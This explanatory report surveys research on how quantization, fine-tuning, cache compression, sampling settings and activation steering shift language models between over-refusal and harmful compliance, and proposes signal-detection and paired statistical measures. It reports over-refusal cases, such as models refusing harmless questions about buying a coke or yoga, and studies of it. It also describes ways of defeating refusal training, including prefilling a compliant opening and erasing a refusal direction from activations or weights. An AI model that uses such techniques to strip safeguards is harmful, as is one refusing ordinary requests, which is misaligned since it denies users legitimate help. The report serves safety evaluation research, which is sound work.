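# Why the same change can make one language model refuse too much and another comply with harmful requests

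## What are over-refusal and unsafe compliance, and what kinds of change can cause them?

Developers train chat models to answer most requests and to refuse a small class of harmful ones, such as requests for help with a robbery or a weapon. This training can fail in two ways. *Harmful compliance*, or unsafe compliance, means that the model helps with a harmful request. *Over-refusal* means that it declines a harmless one. After release, other people compress the model to fit on a phone, train it further on their own data, or change how it picks its words. Any of these changes can raise or lower either failure rate, usually unintentionally.

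It is hard to predict whether a change will make a model refuse more or comply more. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared three small chat models with copies that store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16. The copy of Llama-3.2-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model from Meta, complied with fewer jailbreaks (prompts that disguise a harmful request to get it past the model's training) than the original. The copy of Qwen2.5-3B, a model of about the same size from Alibaba, more often continued a harmful reply when Kaya supplied its first few tokens. The third model showed no significant change in either test. The Llama copy also refused more harmless requests that read like jailbreaks, so it had not simply become safer.

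Most of these experiments use open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, because outside researchers need the weights to compress or edit a model. Many of these models have fewer than 10 billion parameters, and experiments on them do not measure how the largest commercial systems behave.

### Two failures and four cells

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) reports a well-known example of over-refusal. Llama-2-70b-chat refused to answer "Where can I buy a can of coke?", saying that the question concerned illegal drugs. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (Cao, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of harmful compliance. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at first refused to explain how to rob a bank, but after a short round of further training on ordinary, harmless examples, it answered the same request with a numbered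 plan.

| | Model refuses | Model complies |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful request** | Correct refusal | Harmful compliance |
| **Harmless request** | Over-refusal | Correct help |

Each row needs its own prompts, because a test that covers only one row can miss a large change in the other. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, measured both rows for eight models with fewer than 2 billion parameters. When they compressed Qwen2.5-0.5B to 4 bits, its refusal rate for harmful requests changed by one point, which is within chance, but its refusal rate for safe requests rose by 22.4 points.

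Replies do not always fit the two columns. Röttger and colleagues count partial refusals separately, as when a model objects to "killing time" at an airport and then suggests ways to pass the time there. Cao and colleagues add labels for deflection (a lecture or a safe alternative instead of the requested help) and for incoherent text. Refusals can therefore fall without an equal rise in harmful compliance. The *judge* that assigns the labels can be a list of keywords, a trained classifier, another language model or a person.

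Two more terms describe a model across both rows. Its *threshold* is how readily it refuses overall, and a lower threshold means more refusals of harmful and harmless requests alike. Its *separation* is how well its refusals distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, wherever the threshold lies. In Röttger and colleagues' test of Mistral-7B, adding a system prompt (the standing instructions that a deployer puts ahead of the conversation) seems mostly to have lowered the threshold. Without one, the model fully refused 0.8% of safe prompts but complied with even the most unsafe ones. With one that told it to be careful, it gave fewer unsafe replies but fully refused 9.6% of safe prompts. GPT-4 showed better separation in the same test, refusing all but one of the unsafe prompts while fully refusing 6.4% of the safe ones.

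For a single prompt, the *margin* is the model's score for refusing minus its score for complying. A change to the model switches its response between refusing and complying when the change moves the margin across zero.

A handful of prompt sets recur throughout this literature.

- AdvBench consists of 520 short, direct harmful instructions.
- HarmBench, from Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, is broader, with 510 harmful behaviours in seven categories from cybercrime to misinformation, 110 of which involve images.
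- XSTest has 250 safe prompts that sound unsafe and 200 unsafe contrasts, which its makers wrote by changing as little as possible ("kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person").
- WildJailbreak, from Jiang, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *WildTeaming at Scale*, pairs harmful and benign requests twice over, once in plain wording and once in the style of a jailbreak.

WildJailbreak's evaluation set has only 210 benign prompts written in the style of jailbreaks, but they show whether a model that resists more jailbreaks has recognised the harm or is only reacting to the style.

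### The kinds of change

A *perturbation* is any change to a model's weights, internal activations or output scores. Weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and activations are the numbers it computes as it processes and generates text. The model computes an output score for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. A perturbation can be random or deliberate, large or small.

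*Quantization* stores a model's numbers at lower precision. At 4 bits, a weight can take only sixteen values. A common method splits the weights into groups of 64, spaces sixteen values evenly over each group's range, and rounds every weight to the nearest one. If a group runs from −0.30 to 0.45, the allowed values are 0.05 apart, and a weight of 0.12 becomes 0.10. The difference, here −0.02, is the *rounding error*. A quantized model is in effect the original model with a rounding error added to nearly every weight.

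Quantization is among the most ordinary changes made to a model. Chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, as Kaya points out. These copies take up about a quarter of the space of the originals. Third parties often make them with a single command, and people tend to check only their capability. Some developers quantize before release. OpenAI's two open-weight models store more than 90% of their parameters at 4.25 bits each, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which lets the smaller one run in 16 GB of memory. OpenAI applied this quantization during the later stages of training, so training could adapt to the rounding, which isn't possible when a third party converts a finished model.

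Quantization can also target the *attention cache*, or KV cache. This cache holds the key and value vectors already computed for every earlier token, which the model uses to produce each new token. Serving software keeps these vectors in memory, and in long conversations they account for most of the memory use. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, describe compressing them as standard practice. Compression leaves the model's weights unchanged but introduces errors into the stored vectors.

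Fine-tuning, the usual way to customise a deployed model, means training a finished model further on new examples. Even a little fine-tuning can change what a model refuses. In Cao and colleagues' bank-robbery case, 200 training steps on 1,600 examples from Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions with answers, were enough to change whether the model refused. The same amount of training on school mathematics problems left the refusal in place. Neither dataset had anything to do with crime.

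Two other ordinary settings act on the output scores. A model turns its score *z* for each token into a probability proportional to exp(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the *sampling temperature*. The model nearly always picks the top-scoring token at a low temperature, while a high temperature makes less likely tokens more probable, and one of those may be the "Sure" that opens a compliant reply. *Logit bias* adds a constant to the scores of chosen tokens before the model picks one. At a temperature of 1, a bias of *b* multiplies a token's odds by *e* to the power *b*, so a bias of 5 makes the odds about 148 times as high. OpenAI lets developers set the bias from −100, which usually blocks a token, to 100, which all but forces it. Its help page gives the harmless example of making the word "microwave" appear more often on a recipe site, where a bias of 5 works well, 1 often has no effect, and 10 makes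 the word appear too often.

Random noise and steering are used mostly in research. Researchers add noise to weights or activations to learn whether an effect comes from one particular error or would follow from any disturbance of that size. *Steering* adds a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. One common use outside research is to stop an open model from refusing by making a similar, permanent edit to its weights.

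### Where refusal sits in a model

Two findings from 2024 explain why such different changes might all affect refusal. The earlier one, from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), concerns where in a reply refusal happens. The paper compared safety-trained chat models with the base models they were built from. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its reply with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Along a harmful answer, the chat and base models' next-token probabilities differed much more at the first few tokens than later on, which showed that safety training had mostly changed how replies begin.

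They then tested how much those openings affect the rest of the reply. Base models, which have had no safety training, gave harmful answers to most of the instructions. Forcing the reply to start with "I apologize, but I cannot" cut the rate of harmful answers from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama-2-7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma-7B. When they instead began a safety-trained model's reply with the first tokens of a harmful answer, the rate rose from near zero to over 50% as they supplied more tokens. This technique, called prefilling, is the one Kaya used on Qwen2.5-3B. A perturbation can thus change the whole reply by altering only a few early choices, and Qi and colleagues argue that this is why random sampling and brief fine-tuning can both undo refusals.

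The other finding concerns the activations. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations of each group at every layer, at the tokens just before the reply begins. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives a vector **r** for each layer and position. They kept the one that best controlled refusal on separate prompts. With **r̂** as the same vector scaled to length one, they could change any activation **x** in two ways:

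- erase the direction, **x′** = **x** − (**r̂** · **x**) **r̂**, at every layer and token;
- add the direction, **x′** = **x** + **r**, at one layer.

Erasing this direction from the models' activations led them to answer harmful requests that they had refused before, while adding it led them to refuse harmless ones. With the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". A change that happens to shift a model's activations along this direction could therefore cause either failure, depending on which way it shifts them.

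The erasure was less effective on Llama-2 7B when the model had its default system prompt. Arditi and colleagues also made the erasure permanent by editing the model's weights, then tested the result on HarmBench. The edited model gave harmful help on 79.9% of requests without the prompt, but on only 22.6% with it.

Later work has also qualified the claim that a single direction controls refusal. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal, including refusals of incomplete questions and of tasks that a model cannot perform. In the one model for which they report these similarities, the directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Yet in all three models they tested, which had 7 to 9 billion parameters, pushing the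 activations along any of these directions raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. When they erased the safety direction, many refusals unrelated to safety remained. It therefore seems better to speak of *a* refusal direction, meaning any direction along which moving the activations makes refusal more or less likely.

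### Four possible outcomes

Researchers measure the effect of a perturbation by running the original and changed models on the same prompts and comparing the labels. The *shift* is the net change in the refusal or compliance rate. *Churn* is the share of prompts whose label changed in either direction. If 30 of 500 prompts change from refusal to compliance and another 30 change from compliance to refusal, churn is 12% and the shift is zero.

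A model can become more cautious, complying with fewer harmful requests but refusing more benign ones. On jailbreak-style prompts, the 4-bit Llama-3.2-3B's compliance with harmful requests fell from 45.0% to 34.8%, and its refusals of benign requests rose by 5.7 points, though the refusal figure comes from an exploratory comparison. Its refusals hardly changed on XSTest's plainly worded safe prompts, so "more cautious" describes a model's behavior only on a particular kind of prompt.

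A model can also become less guarded if its refusal threshold moves in the other direction. Abbas and colleagues found this in SmolLM2-360M, a very small Hugging Face model. When it was quantized to 4 bits, the share of harmful AdvBench instructions it failed to refuse rose by 9.8 percentage points, and the share of safe XSTest prompts it refused fell by 7.2 points.

A model can become worse at telling safe requests from unsafe ones, so that both failures rise. After Xu and colleagues compressed the attention cache of Yi-9B to 2 bits, the model refused 85.2% of safe XSTest prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with 54.9% of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused. A change of threshold alone cannot produce both increases, so the model's separation of safe from unsafe prompts must have fallen. In theory, a perturbation could also reduce both failures. Kaya looked for this in the Llama copy,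 where the drop in jailbreak compliance might have suggested it, but did not find it.

Many labels can also change with no net shift in the rates. Kaya's 8-bit copies are much closer to the originals than the 4-bit ones. When the reply had a harmful opening supplied, the 8-bit copies still changed the judged label on 9.6%, 10.1% and 3.0% of prompts in the three models, but the rates moved by at most 1.2 points, within the margin of error. A single prompt that the original refuses and the copy answers is therefore weak evidence that compression has weakened the model, since the reverse may have happened on another prompt.

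## How can both failures be measured on one scale?

A higher refusal rate on harmful requests after a change doesn't by itself show whether the model's separation improved or its threshold fell. *Signal detection theory* combines that rate with the refusal rate on harmless requests. Psychologists use the theory to study how people decide whether a faint signal is present, such as a tone in noise. A listener who answers "yes" more readily will catch more real tones and report more imaginary ones, without hearing any better.

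### Separation and threshold as numbers

For refusals, a harmful request corresponds to the tone and a refusal corresponds to "yes". Let *H* be the refusal rate on harmful prompts and *F* the refusal rate on harmless ones. The theory assumes that each prompt produces some amount of evidence of harm, and that the model refuses when the evidence exceeds a fixed threshold. The evidence follows a bell curve across harmless prompts, and a second bell curve with the same width but a higher mean across harmful prompts. The part of the first curve above the threshold represents over-refusals, and the part of the second curve below it represents harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

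The function *z* turns a rate into a distance measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about 1, 16% gives about −1 and 2.3% gives about −2. The two measures are then:

- separation, *d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*);
- threshold, *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)].

Separation, written *d′*, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. At *d′* = 0, the model refuses harmful and harmless prompts equally often. With the bar midway between the peaks, the model refuses 69% of harmful prompts and 31% of harmless ones when *d′* is 1, and 93% and 7% when *d′* is 3. The threshold *c* is the distance of the bar from that midpoint. When *c* is positive, the model complies with harmful prompts at a higher rate than it refuses harmless ones. Lowering *c* makes the model refuse more of both harmful and harmless prompts.

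The formulas work even if this evidence is never located inside the network, though a model's margin on each prompt is a natural candidate for it. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) caution in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* that *d′* measures how well a model's refusals track harm and does not directly measure whether the model recognises harm. A model could recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway.

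### A worked example

Kaya's rates for Llama-3.2-3B are enough to calculate *d′* and *c*. Kaya did not compute either, so the calculation here is original to this report. On the 400 jailbreak-style harmful prompts, the compliance rates given earlier imply *H* = 55.0% for the original model and 65.2% for the 4-bit copy. On the 210 harmless prompts in the same style, *F* is 9.5% for the original and 15.2% for the 4-bit copy.

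- At full precision, *z*(0.550) = 0.126 and *z*(0.095) = −1.311, so *d′* = 1.44 and *c* = 0.59.
- At 4 bits, *z*(0.652) = 0.391 and *z*(0.152) = −1.028, so *d′* = 1.42 and *c* = 0.32.

Separation barely changed, while the threshold fell by about 0.27. The theory predicts that if the original model's threshold were lowered until it wrongly refused 15.2% of the harmless prompts, with its separation unchanged, it would refuse about 66% of the harmful ones. The 4-bit copy refused almost exactly that share. On these prompts, the copy behaves like a more cautious version of the original that is no better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones.

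This reading is approximate. The 55.0% and 65.2% are rates of unfulfilled requests, so they include incoherent replies as well as refusals. Kaya counted a partly compliant reply to a harmful prompt as compliance, but a partial refusal of a harmless prompt as refusal. The comparison on harmless prompts was also exploratory. A rough 95% interval from Kaya's paired counts puts the change in *c* between −0.39 and −0.16, and the change in *d′* between −0.25 and +0.22. The move toward caution is therefore fairly clear, but a modest gain or loss of separation remains possible.

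### Published uses on refusals

At least two groups have applied these formulas to refusals. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models under 72 system prompts, which varied in what they told the model to prioritise and how explicitly. Average *c* was 0.30 for prompts that prioritised refusing and 0.55 for prompts that prioritised answering, and it was lower for the first group in all 13 models. Making the instructions more explicit lowered average *c* from 0.51 to 0.44, and adding a rule for uncertain cases lowered it to 0.36. Average *d′* stayed between 2.35 and 2.41 for all these types of prompt, and *d′* varied far more between models than between prompts.

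Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, attached a plain white image to text requests that never mentioned an image. They used 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky and 655 harmful ones, and tested 17 open models in 22 settings (some models have a reasoning mode that can be on or off). The image clearly moved the threshold in 17 settings, toward more refusal in 10 and less in 7. In one version of LLaVA-1.5-7B, refusals fell from 61.8% to 29.3% for harmful requests and from 20.9% to 4.8% for harmless ones. This was almost purely a threshold shift, since *c* rose by 0.85 while *d′*, which measures how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, changed by 0.01.

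Separation fell clearly in 8 of the 22 settings and rose in 3. With the blank image, Pixtral-12B's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 48.2% to 23.8%, but it refused no fewer harmless ones, and its *d′* fell by 0.75.

Both groups changed the model's input, not the model itself. Their results show that the method can distinguish the two kinds of change, but they do not establish what compression or fine-tuning does. Work on other tasks suggests that changing the model can shift both the threshold (*c*) and the separation (*d′*). *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026) describes steering a vision-language model toward fear while it judged hazards from damaged buildings. The steering lowered *c* from 1.35 to −0.16, as intended, but also lowered *d′* from 1.52 to 1.03. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether sampling temperature acts as a threshold control when three models answer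 factual questions. Changing the temperature shifted both the threshold and the separation.

### What other scores make of the same data

Most papers on refusal report simpler scores than *d′* and *c*. These scores differ on which of Kaya's two versions of Llama-3.2-3B is better.

| Score | Full precision | 4 bits | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| *H* and *F* side by side | 55.0%, 9.5% | 65.2%, 15.2% | None |
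| Separation *d′* | 1.44 | 1.42 | No change |
| Threshold *c* | 0.59 | 0.32 | More cautious |
| *H* − *F* | 0.455 | 0.500 | Better |
| Average of the two error rates | 27.3% | 25.0% | Better |
| F1, with 400 harmful and 210 harmless prompts | 0.69 | 0.75 | Better |
| F1, with 1% of prompts harmful | 0.10 | 0.08 | Worse |
| Cost per 1,000 requests, 1% harmful, a harmful answer costing 10 wrong refusals | 139 | 185 | Worse |
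| The same, a harmful answer costing 100 wrong refusals | 544 | 498 | Better |
| Area under the ROC curve implied by *d′* | 0.845 | 0.842 | No change |

The rise in *H* − *F* from 0.455 to 0.500 does not by itself show better discrimination, because under the bell-curve model *H* − *F* depends on the threshold as well as on separation. For a fixed *d′*, it peaks at *c* = 0. The original model had *c* = 0.59, so lowering its threshold part of the way to zero would have raised *H* − *F* with no gain in separation. At a *d′* of 1.44, changing the threshold alone can raise *H* − *F* to about 0.53.

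The average error equals half of 1 − (*H* − *F*), and balanced accuracy is one minus the average error, so both are the same score in another form. These scores can be nearly equal for models that fail in opposite ways. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark that tests whether models call an external tool at the right times. Gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it most of the time.

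*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a version of Llama 3 with its refusals removed was given safety training. Before the training, harmful prompts succeeded 83% of the time, and the model refused 7% of harmless ones. After fine-tuning on refusals mixed with ordinary instructions, under 1% of harmful prompts succeeded, but the model refused 90% of harmless ones, including 96% of a set of school mathematics problems. The paper's combined score, which it calls an average but which is the sum of the two error rates, was 89.95 before the training and 90.04 after, so the score alone would suggest that the training had done nothing.

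F1 is the harmonic mean of *H* and the share of the model's refusals that were correct. It does not count harmless prompts that the model answers, and it depends on how many prompts of each kind the test contains. In *Refusal Tokens*, Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) tested models on 1,000 prompts that they should refuse and 379 that they should answer. One configuration scored 0.935 while wrongly refusing 11.6% of the second group, and another scored 0.938 while wrongly refusing 22.8%. The second configuration scored slightly higher despite nearly twice as many wrong refusals because most of the test prompts were ones it should refuse. In the Llama example, the 4-bit copy looks better on a test with mostly harmful prompts and worse on a test with 1% harmful prompts.

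Plain accuracy has the same weakness. If 1% of requests are harmful, a model that never refuses is 99% accurate. *Do Language Models Know When They'll Refuse?* (Gondil, 2026) tested models on a related task, predicting whether they would refuse a request. Accuracy and separation ranked two of the models in opposite orders. Llama 3.1 405B had better separation than GPT-5.2 (a *d′* of 3.29 against 2.40) but lower accuracy (80.0% against 88.9%), because it predicted refusal far too readily.

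#### Putting a price on each failure

A developer has to care about the balance of errors as well as about separation, and expected cost makes the balance explicit. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *C*ₕ the cost of answering a harmful request and *C*ᵣ the cost of wrongly refusing a harmless one. The expected cost per request is

*p* *C*ₕ (1 − *H*) + (1 − *p*) *C*ᵣ *F*.

Going from the original Llama to the 4-bit copy reduces the expected loss from harmful answers by 0.102 *p* *C*ₕ and increases the expected loss from wrong refusals by 0.057 (1 − *p*) *C*ᵣ. The change is worthwhile only if *C*ₕ/*C*ᵣ exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p* × 0.057/0.102. If 1% of requests are harmful, a harmful answer must be more than about 55 times as bad as a wrong refusal. At 10% the threshold is about 5, and at 50% it is 0.56. An evaluator who uses *H* − *F* in effect assumes that half of requests are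 harmful and that both errors are equally bad, which few deployments would match.

These figures are based on the assumption that harmless users write in the style of jailbreaks. Most do not, and on plainly worded safe prompts the 4-bit copy refused no more often than the original. Unnecessary refusals therefore probably harm ordinary users much less than the formula implies, and the break-even ratio is probably correspondingly lower.

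The same quantities determine the best place for the bar. With two bell curves of equal width, the threshold that minimises expected cost is

*c*\* = ln[(1 − *p*) *C*ᵣ / (*p* *C*ₕ)] / *d′*.

With *p* at 1% and *d′* at 1.43, a cost ratio of 55 gives a best *c* of about 0.41, between the original's 0.59 and the copy's 0.32. A ratio of 10 gives about 1.6, and a ratio of 1,000 gives about −1.6, so no single value of *c* is right for every cost ratio. Gupta and Tanwisuth suggest writing system prompts so that the refusal threshold suits the relative costs of the two failures. The hard part is agreeing on those costs, because harmful answers about lock-picking and nerve agents are not equally harmful, and a single *C*ₕ assigns them the same cost.

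#### Curves instead of points

A *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve plots *H* against *F* as the threshold moves from one extreme to the other. Changing only the threshold moves a model along its curve, while better separation raises the whole curve. The area under the curve ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

Drawing a real curve requires a way to move the threshold. Jain and colleagues added one by training Llama 3 8B to begin each reply with one of two special tokens, one for refusing and one for responding. The model refuses when the probability of the refusing token exceeds a threshold the operator sets, so varying that threshold traces the curve. The threshold didn't control every refusal. In one test, wrong refusals never fell below about 35%, because the underlying model sometimes refused without the refusing token. Their prompts also cover more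 than harmful requests, including questions that are incomplete or rest on a false premise.

Ordinary chat models have no such control, so a test of a model and its compressed copy gives one point for each. Gupta and Tanwisuth calculated their curves from the formula rather than measuring them with a sweep, and they present them as descriptive summaries. The area under such a curve is calculated from *d′*, so it adds no information to it. A measured curve does add information, but the area under it averages over thresholds that nobody would deploy and doesn't show where on the curve the model operates.

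Reporting *H* and *F* side by side discards the least information, but when both rates rise, the pair alone does not show whether the model has improved. The most useful report gives both rates, the number of prompts used to measure each, and *d′* and *c*.

### Where the measures break down

The bell curves are an assumption. If evidence varies more among harmful prompts than among harmless ones, moving the bar alone will change *d′*, and one point per model cannot show whether this is happening. Zhang and colleagues added a check that does not depend on the curves. Within each prompt set, they counted the prompts that the model newly refused, *a*, and those that it newly answered, *b*, and took the logarithm of (*a* + 0.5)/(*b* + 0.5). This quantity clearly changed on both sets in 14 settings, and in all 14 it had the same sign on both. Kaya's paired counts for Llama give +1.40 on harmful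 prompts (54 newly unfulfilled, 13 newly fulfilled) and +1.16 on harmless ones (17 and 5), which indicates a shift toward caution on both.

#### Rates near 0 or 100%

*z* is infinite when the refusal rate is exactly 0 or 100%. The usual correction is to add 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of prompts. Gupta and Tanwisuth use it, as do Zhang and colleagues. The result then depends on the number of prompts in the test. A model that refuses all of 100 harmful prompts gets *z*(*H*) = 2.58, and one that refuses all of 1,000 gets 3.29, although neither made a mistake.

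Small differences in a refusal rate also have a larger effect on *z* when the rate is near 0% or 100%. Going from 98% to 99% changes *z* about eleven times as much as going from 50% to 51%. With the blank image, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct's refusals of harmful requests rose from 96.9% to 98.5%, and its refusals of harmless ones rose from 50.3% to 77.6%. Zhang and colleagues' formula gives a fall in *d′* of 0.47, but seven more refusals among the 655 harmful requests would have removed nearly all of that fall. *F* is often more informative for a model that already refuses almost everything harmful.

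Very high values of *d′* are also suspect when the test is small. Gemini-3.1-Pro had the highest value in Gupta and Tanwisuth's study, at 4.08. But they tested it and two other leading commercial models on only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the open models, and they warn against comparing absolute values across the two groups.

#### Harmful and harmless prompts that do not match

Separation depends on both the model and the prompts. The Llama example shows how badly mismatched prompt sets can mislead. Suppose an evaluator had kept the jailbreak-style harmful prompts but measured over-refusal on XSTest, where the original refused 17.2% of safe prompts and the copy 16.8%. *d′* would have risen from 1.07 to 1.35, and the evaluator would have reported that 4-bit compression made the model better at recognising harm. In fact, the copy had become more likely to refuse prompts written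 in a jailbreak style, and XSTest contains no such prompts.

The topic and wording of prompts matter as well as their style. Xue and colleagues removed the harmful part from harmful training prompts, so that a request about breaking into a filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. A model fine-tuned to refuse the originals refused 71% of these harmless versions. As the researchers reworded them to be less and less like the originals, the rate fell to 45%. For a fixed *H*, that drop would raise *d′* by about 0.7 with no change to the model. Harmless prompts therefore need to resemble the harmful ones in everything except the harm. XSTest's contrasts and WildJailbreak's paired styles come close to this. Gupta and Tanwisuth's test only partly meets this requirement, because 400 of its 600 harmful requests come from HarmBench and all of its harmless ones come from XSTest.

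Choosing prompts by how the original model behaved causes a different problem. Joad and colleagues built a balanced test with 50 prompts from each of four cells (harmful or harmless, refused or answered). This selection sets the original model's *H* and *F* to 50%, and so its *d′* to zero, however well it tells harmful prompts from harmless ones in ordinary use.

For the same reasons, a *c* of zero does not mean the same thing on every benchmark. Dong and colleagues point out that a threshold estimated from yes-or-no labels depends on the mix of examples in the test. Researchers can safely compare *c* between a model and its altered copy on the same prompts, but not between papers that use different prompts.

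#### Replies that are neither refusal nor help

Scoring methods can mistake incoherent text for good behaviour. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes a judge that labelled any reply without harmful help as non-harmful, so misunderstandings and unusable text got the same label as real refusals. A keyword list makes the opposite error, counting gibberish as an answer because it doesn't contain "I'm sorry". Arditi and colleagues scored refusal and harmful content separately for this reason.

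The measurement is most distorted when an evaluator uses a different kind of label for each prompt set. For example, compression might turn a random tenth of the original Llama's replies into gibberish and change nothing else. If gibberish counts as "did not comply" on harmful prompts, *H* rises from 55.0% to 59.5%. If it counts as "did not refuse" on harmless prompts, *F* falls from 9.5% to about 8.6%. The gibberish alone would then make separation appear to grow from 1.44 to 1.61.

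Helpful replies can also be counted as failures. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only outright refusals toward *H*, so answering a harmful request with a clarifying question or a safe alternative counted as a miss, even though it did no harm. An evaluator can limit both problems by applying the same definition of refusal to both sets and by reporting separate rates for incoherent replies and safe alternatives.

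## How can a real shift be told from chance and scoring error?

A model and its altered copy can have different measured refusal rates even if the alteration did not change the tendency to refuse. Some replies change from refusal to compliance, or the reverse, by chance. The judge may also make different mistakes on the two models' replies. Either problem can produce a false shift in *H* or *F*, and so in *d′* and *c*.

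### Churn without a shift

Kaya's 8-bit copies assigned almost the same likelihood to harmless reference text as the original models did. But when Kaya began the replies to harmful requests with a compliant opening, only a minority of the copies' replies matched the original's token for token: 8% for Qwen2.5-3B, 35% for Llama-3.2-3B and 7% for Qwen3-4B. The judged labels for these same copies changed on 3 to 10% of prompts, with no significant change in any rate. The software itself added no randomness, since 100 replies regenerated from the same unaltered weights were identical in both models Kaya checked.

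Kaya attributes the changed labels to prompts near the boundary between refusal and compliance. With a compliant opening in place, many replies could easily either comply or refuse, so a small rounding error changes one early token and the rest of the reply follows from it. Prompts whose margin starts close to zero cross zero in both directions.

Labels can also change when the weights stay the same. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) ran 876 harmful prompts through four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using four temperatures and five random seeds at each. A language model labelled every reply as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of prompts received more than one label over the 20 runs.

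That figure is not directly comparable with Kaya's churn, because a label has many more chances to change over 20 runs than over two. Using three labels also raised the average, which fell from 24.9% to 11.4% when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 5 to 12% of prompts still changed label. Some of those changes came from the judge. Qwen2.5-7B gave five byte-identical replies to each of 154 prompts, and the judge still labelled the replies to 9 of those prompts inconsistently.

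Ordinary accuracy benchmarks show the same pattern on a larger scale. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) collected 1,707 public comparisons between a compressed model and its original. The median churn was 12.0%, about five times the median net change in accuracy. The two models had exactly the same score in 145 comparisons, but they got different questions right in 128 of those.

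### Counting the prompts that changed

A real shift shows up as an imbalance among the changed prompts. If the copy newly refuses *a* of *N* prompts and newly answers *b*, churn is (*a* + *b*)/*N* and the shift in the refusal rate is (*a* − *b*)/*N*. If the alteration has no net effect, each changed prompt is equally likely to be a new refusal or a new answer. *McNemar's test* gives the probability that a fair coin would split *a* + *b* tosses at least as unevenly as the data. The test excludes prompts that both models refuse or both answer.

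Two of Kaya's 4-bit results for Llama-3.2-3B show why the direction of the label changes matters more than their number. When a compliant opening was supplied, the label changed on 104 of 562 prompts, 52 in each direction, so the net shift was zero. On the 400 jailbreak prompts, with no supplied opening, only 67 labels changed, but 54 of them moved toward non-compliance and 13 moved the other way. If each change were equally likely to go either way, a split that uneven would occur about once in two million tries.

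Churn alone is therefore a poor sign of a real shift. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) tested two 8-bit versions of Llama-3.1-8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions. One scored differently from the original model on 8.7% of questions but lost no accuracy. The other, which also compressed the attention cache, scored differently on 9.0% and lost 0.79 percentage points of accuracy, far more than chance would explain. Even changes that are lossless in theory, such as moving the model to different hardware, altered 1.3 to 2.8% of scores.

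Using the same prompts for both models also makes the test more sensitive, because some prompts are harder to refuse than others and pairing removes that variation from the comparison. On Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, the standard error of the shift is about 2.0 points when calculated from the pairs, but would be 3.4 points if the two rates were treated as coming from separate sets of prompts.

#### Showing that nothing changed

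A non-significant result does not show that the copy behaves like the original, because a small test can miss even a large shift. To support a claim of no change, an evaluator has to choose an *equivalence margin* in advance, meaning the largest shift that would not matter in practice. (This is unrelated to a prompt's margin.) The copy passes if the 90% confidence interval for the shift lies entirely within the equivalence margin. Kaya set the margin at ±5 points. For 4-bit Llama with a compliant opening, the judge's labels gave an interval from −3.0 to +3.0, which passes. A smaller set of human labels gave an estimated shift of only +0.7, but the interval ran from −9.1 to +10.7, so that result is inconclusive.

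The number of prompts that this takes depends on churn. Singh's formula, for an 80% chance of passing when the true shift is zero, comes to

*N* ≈ 6.2 × churn / *δ*²,

where *δ* is the equivalence margin and both quantities are fractions.

| Churn | Prompts needed for ±5 points | Prompts needed for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 124 | 773 |
| 10% | 248 | 1,546 |
| 18.5% (4-bit Llama, opening supplied) | 458 | 2,860 |

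If 10% of prompts switch between refusal and compliance after a change to the model, XSTest's 250 safe prompts are just enough to show that the overall refusal rate moved by no more than 5 percentage points in either direction. They are far too few to show that it moved by no more than 2. Many reports that compression "did not affect over-refusal" probably rest on tests too small to support that claim.

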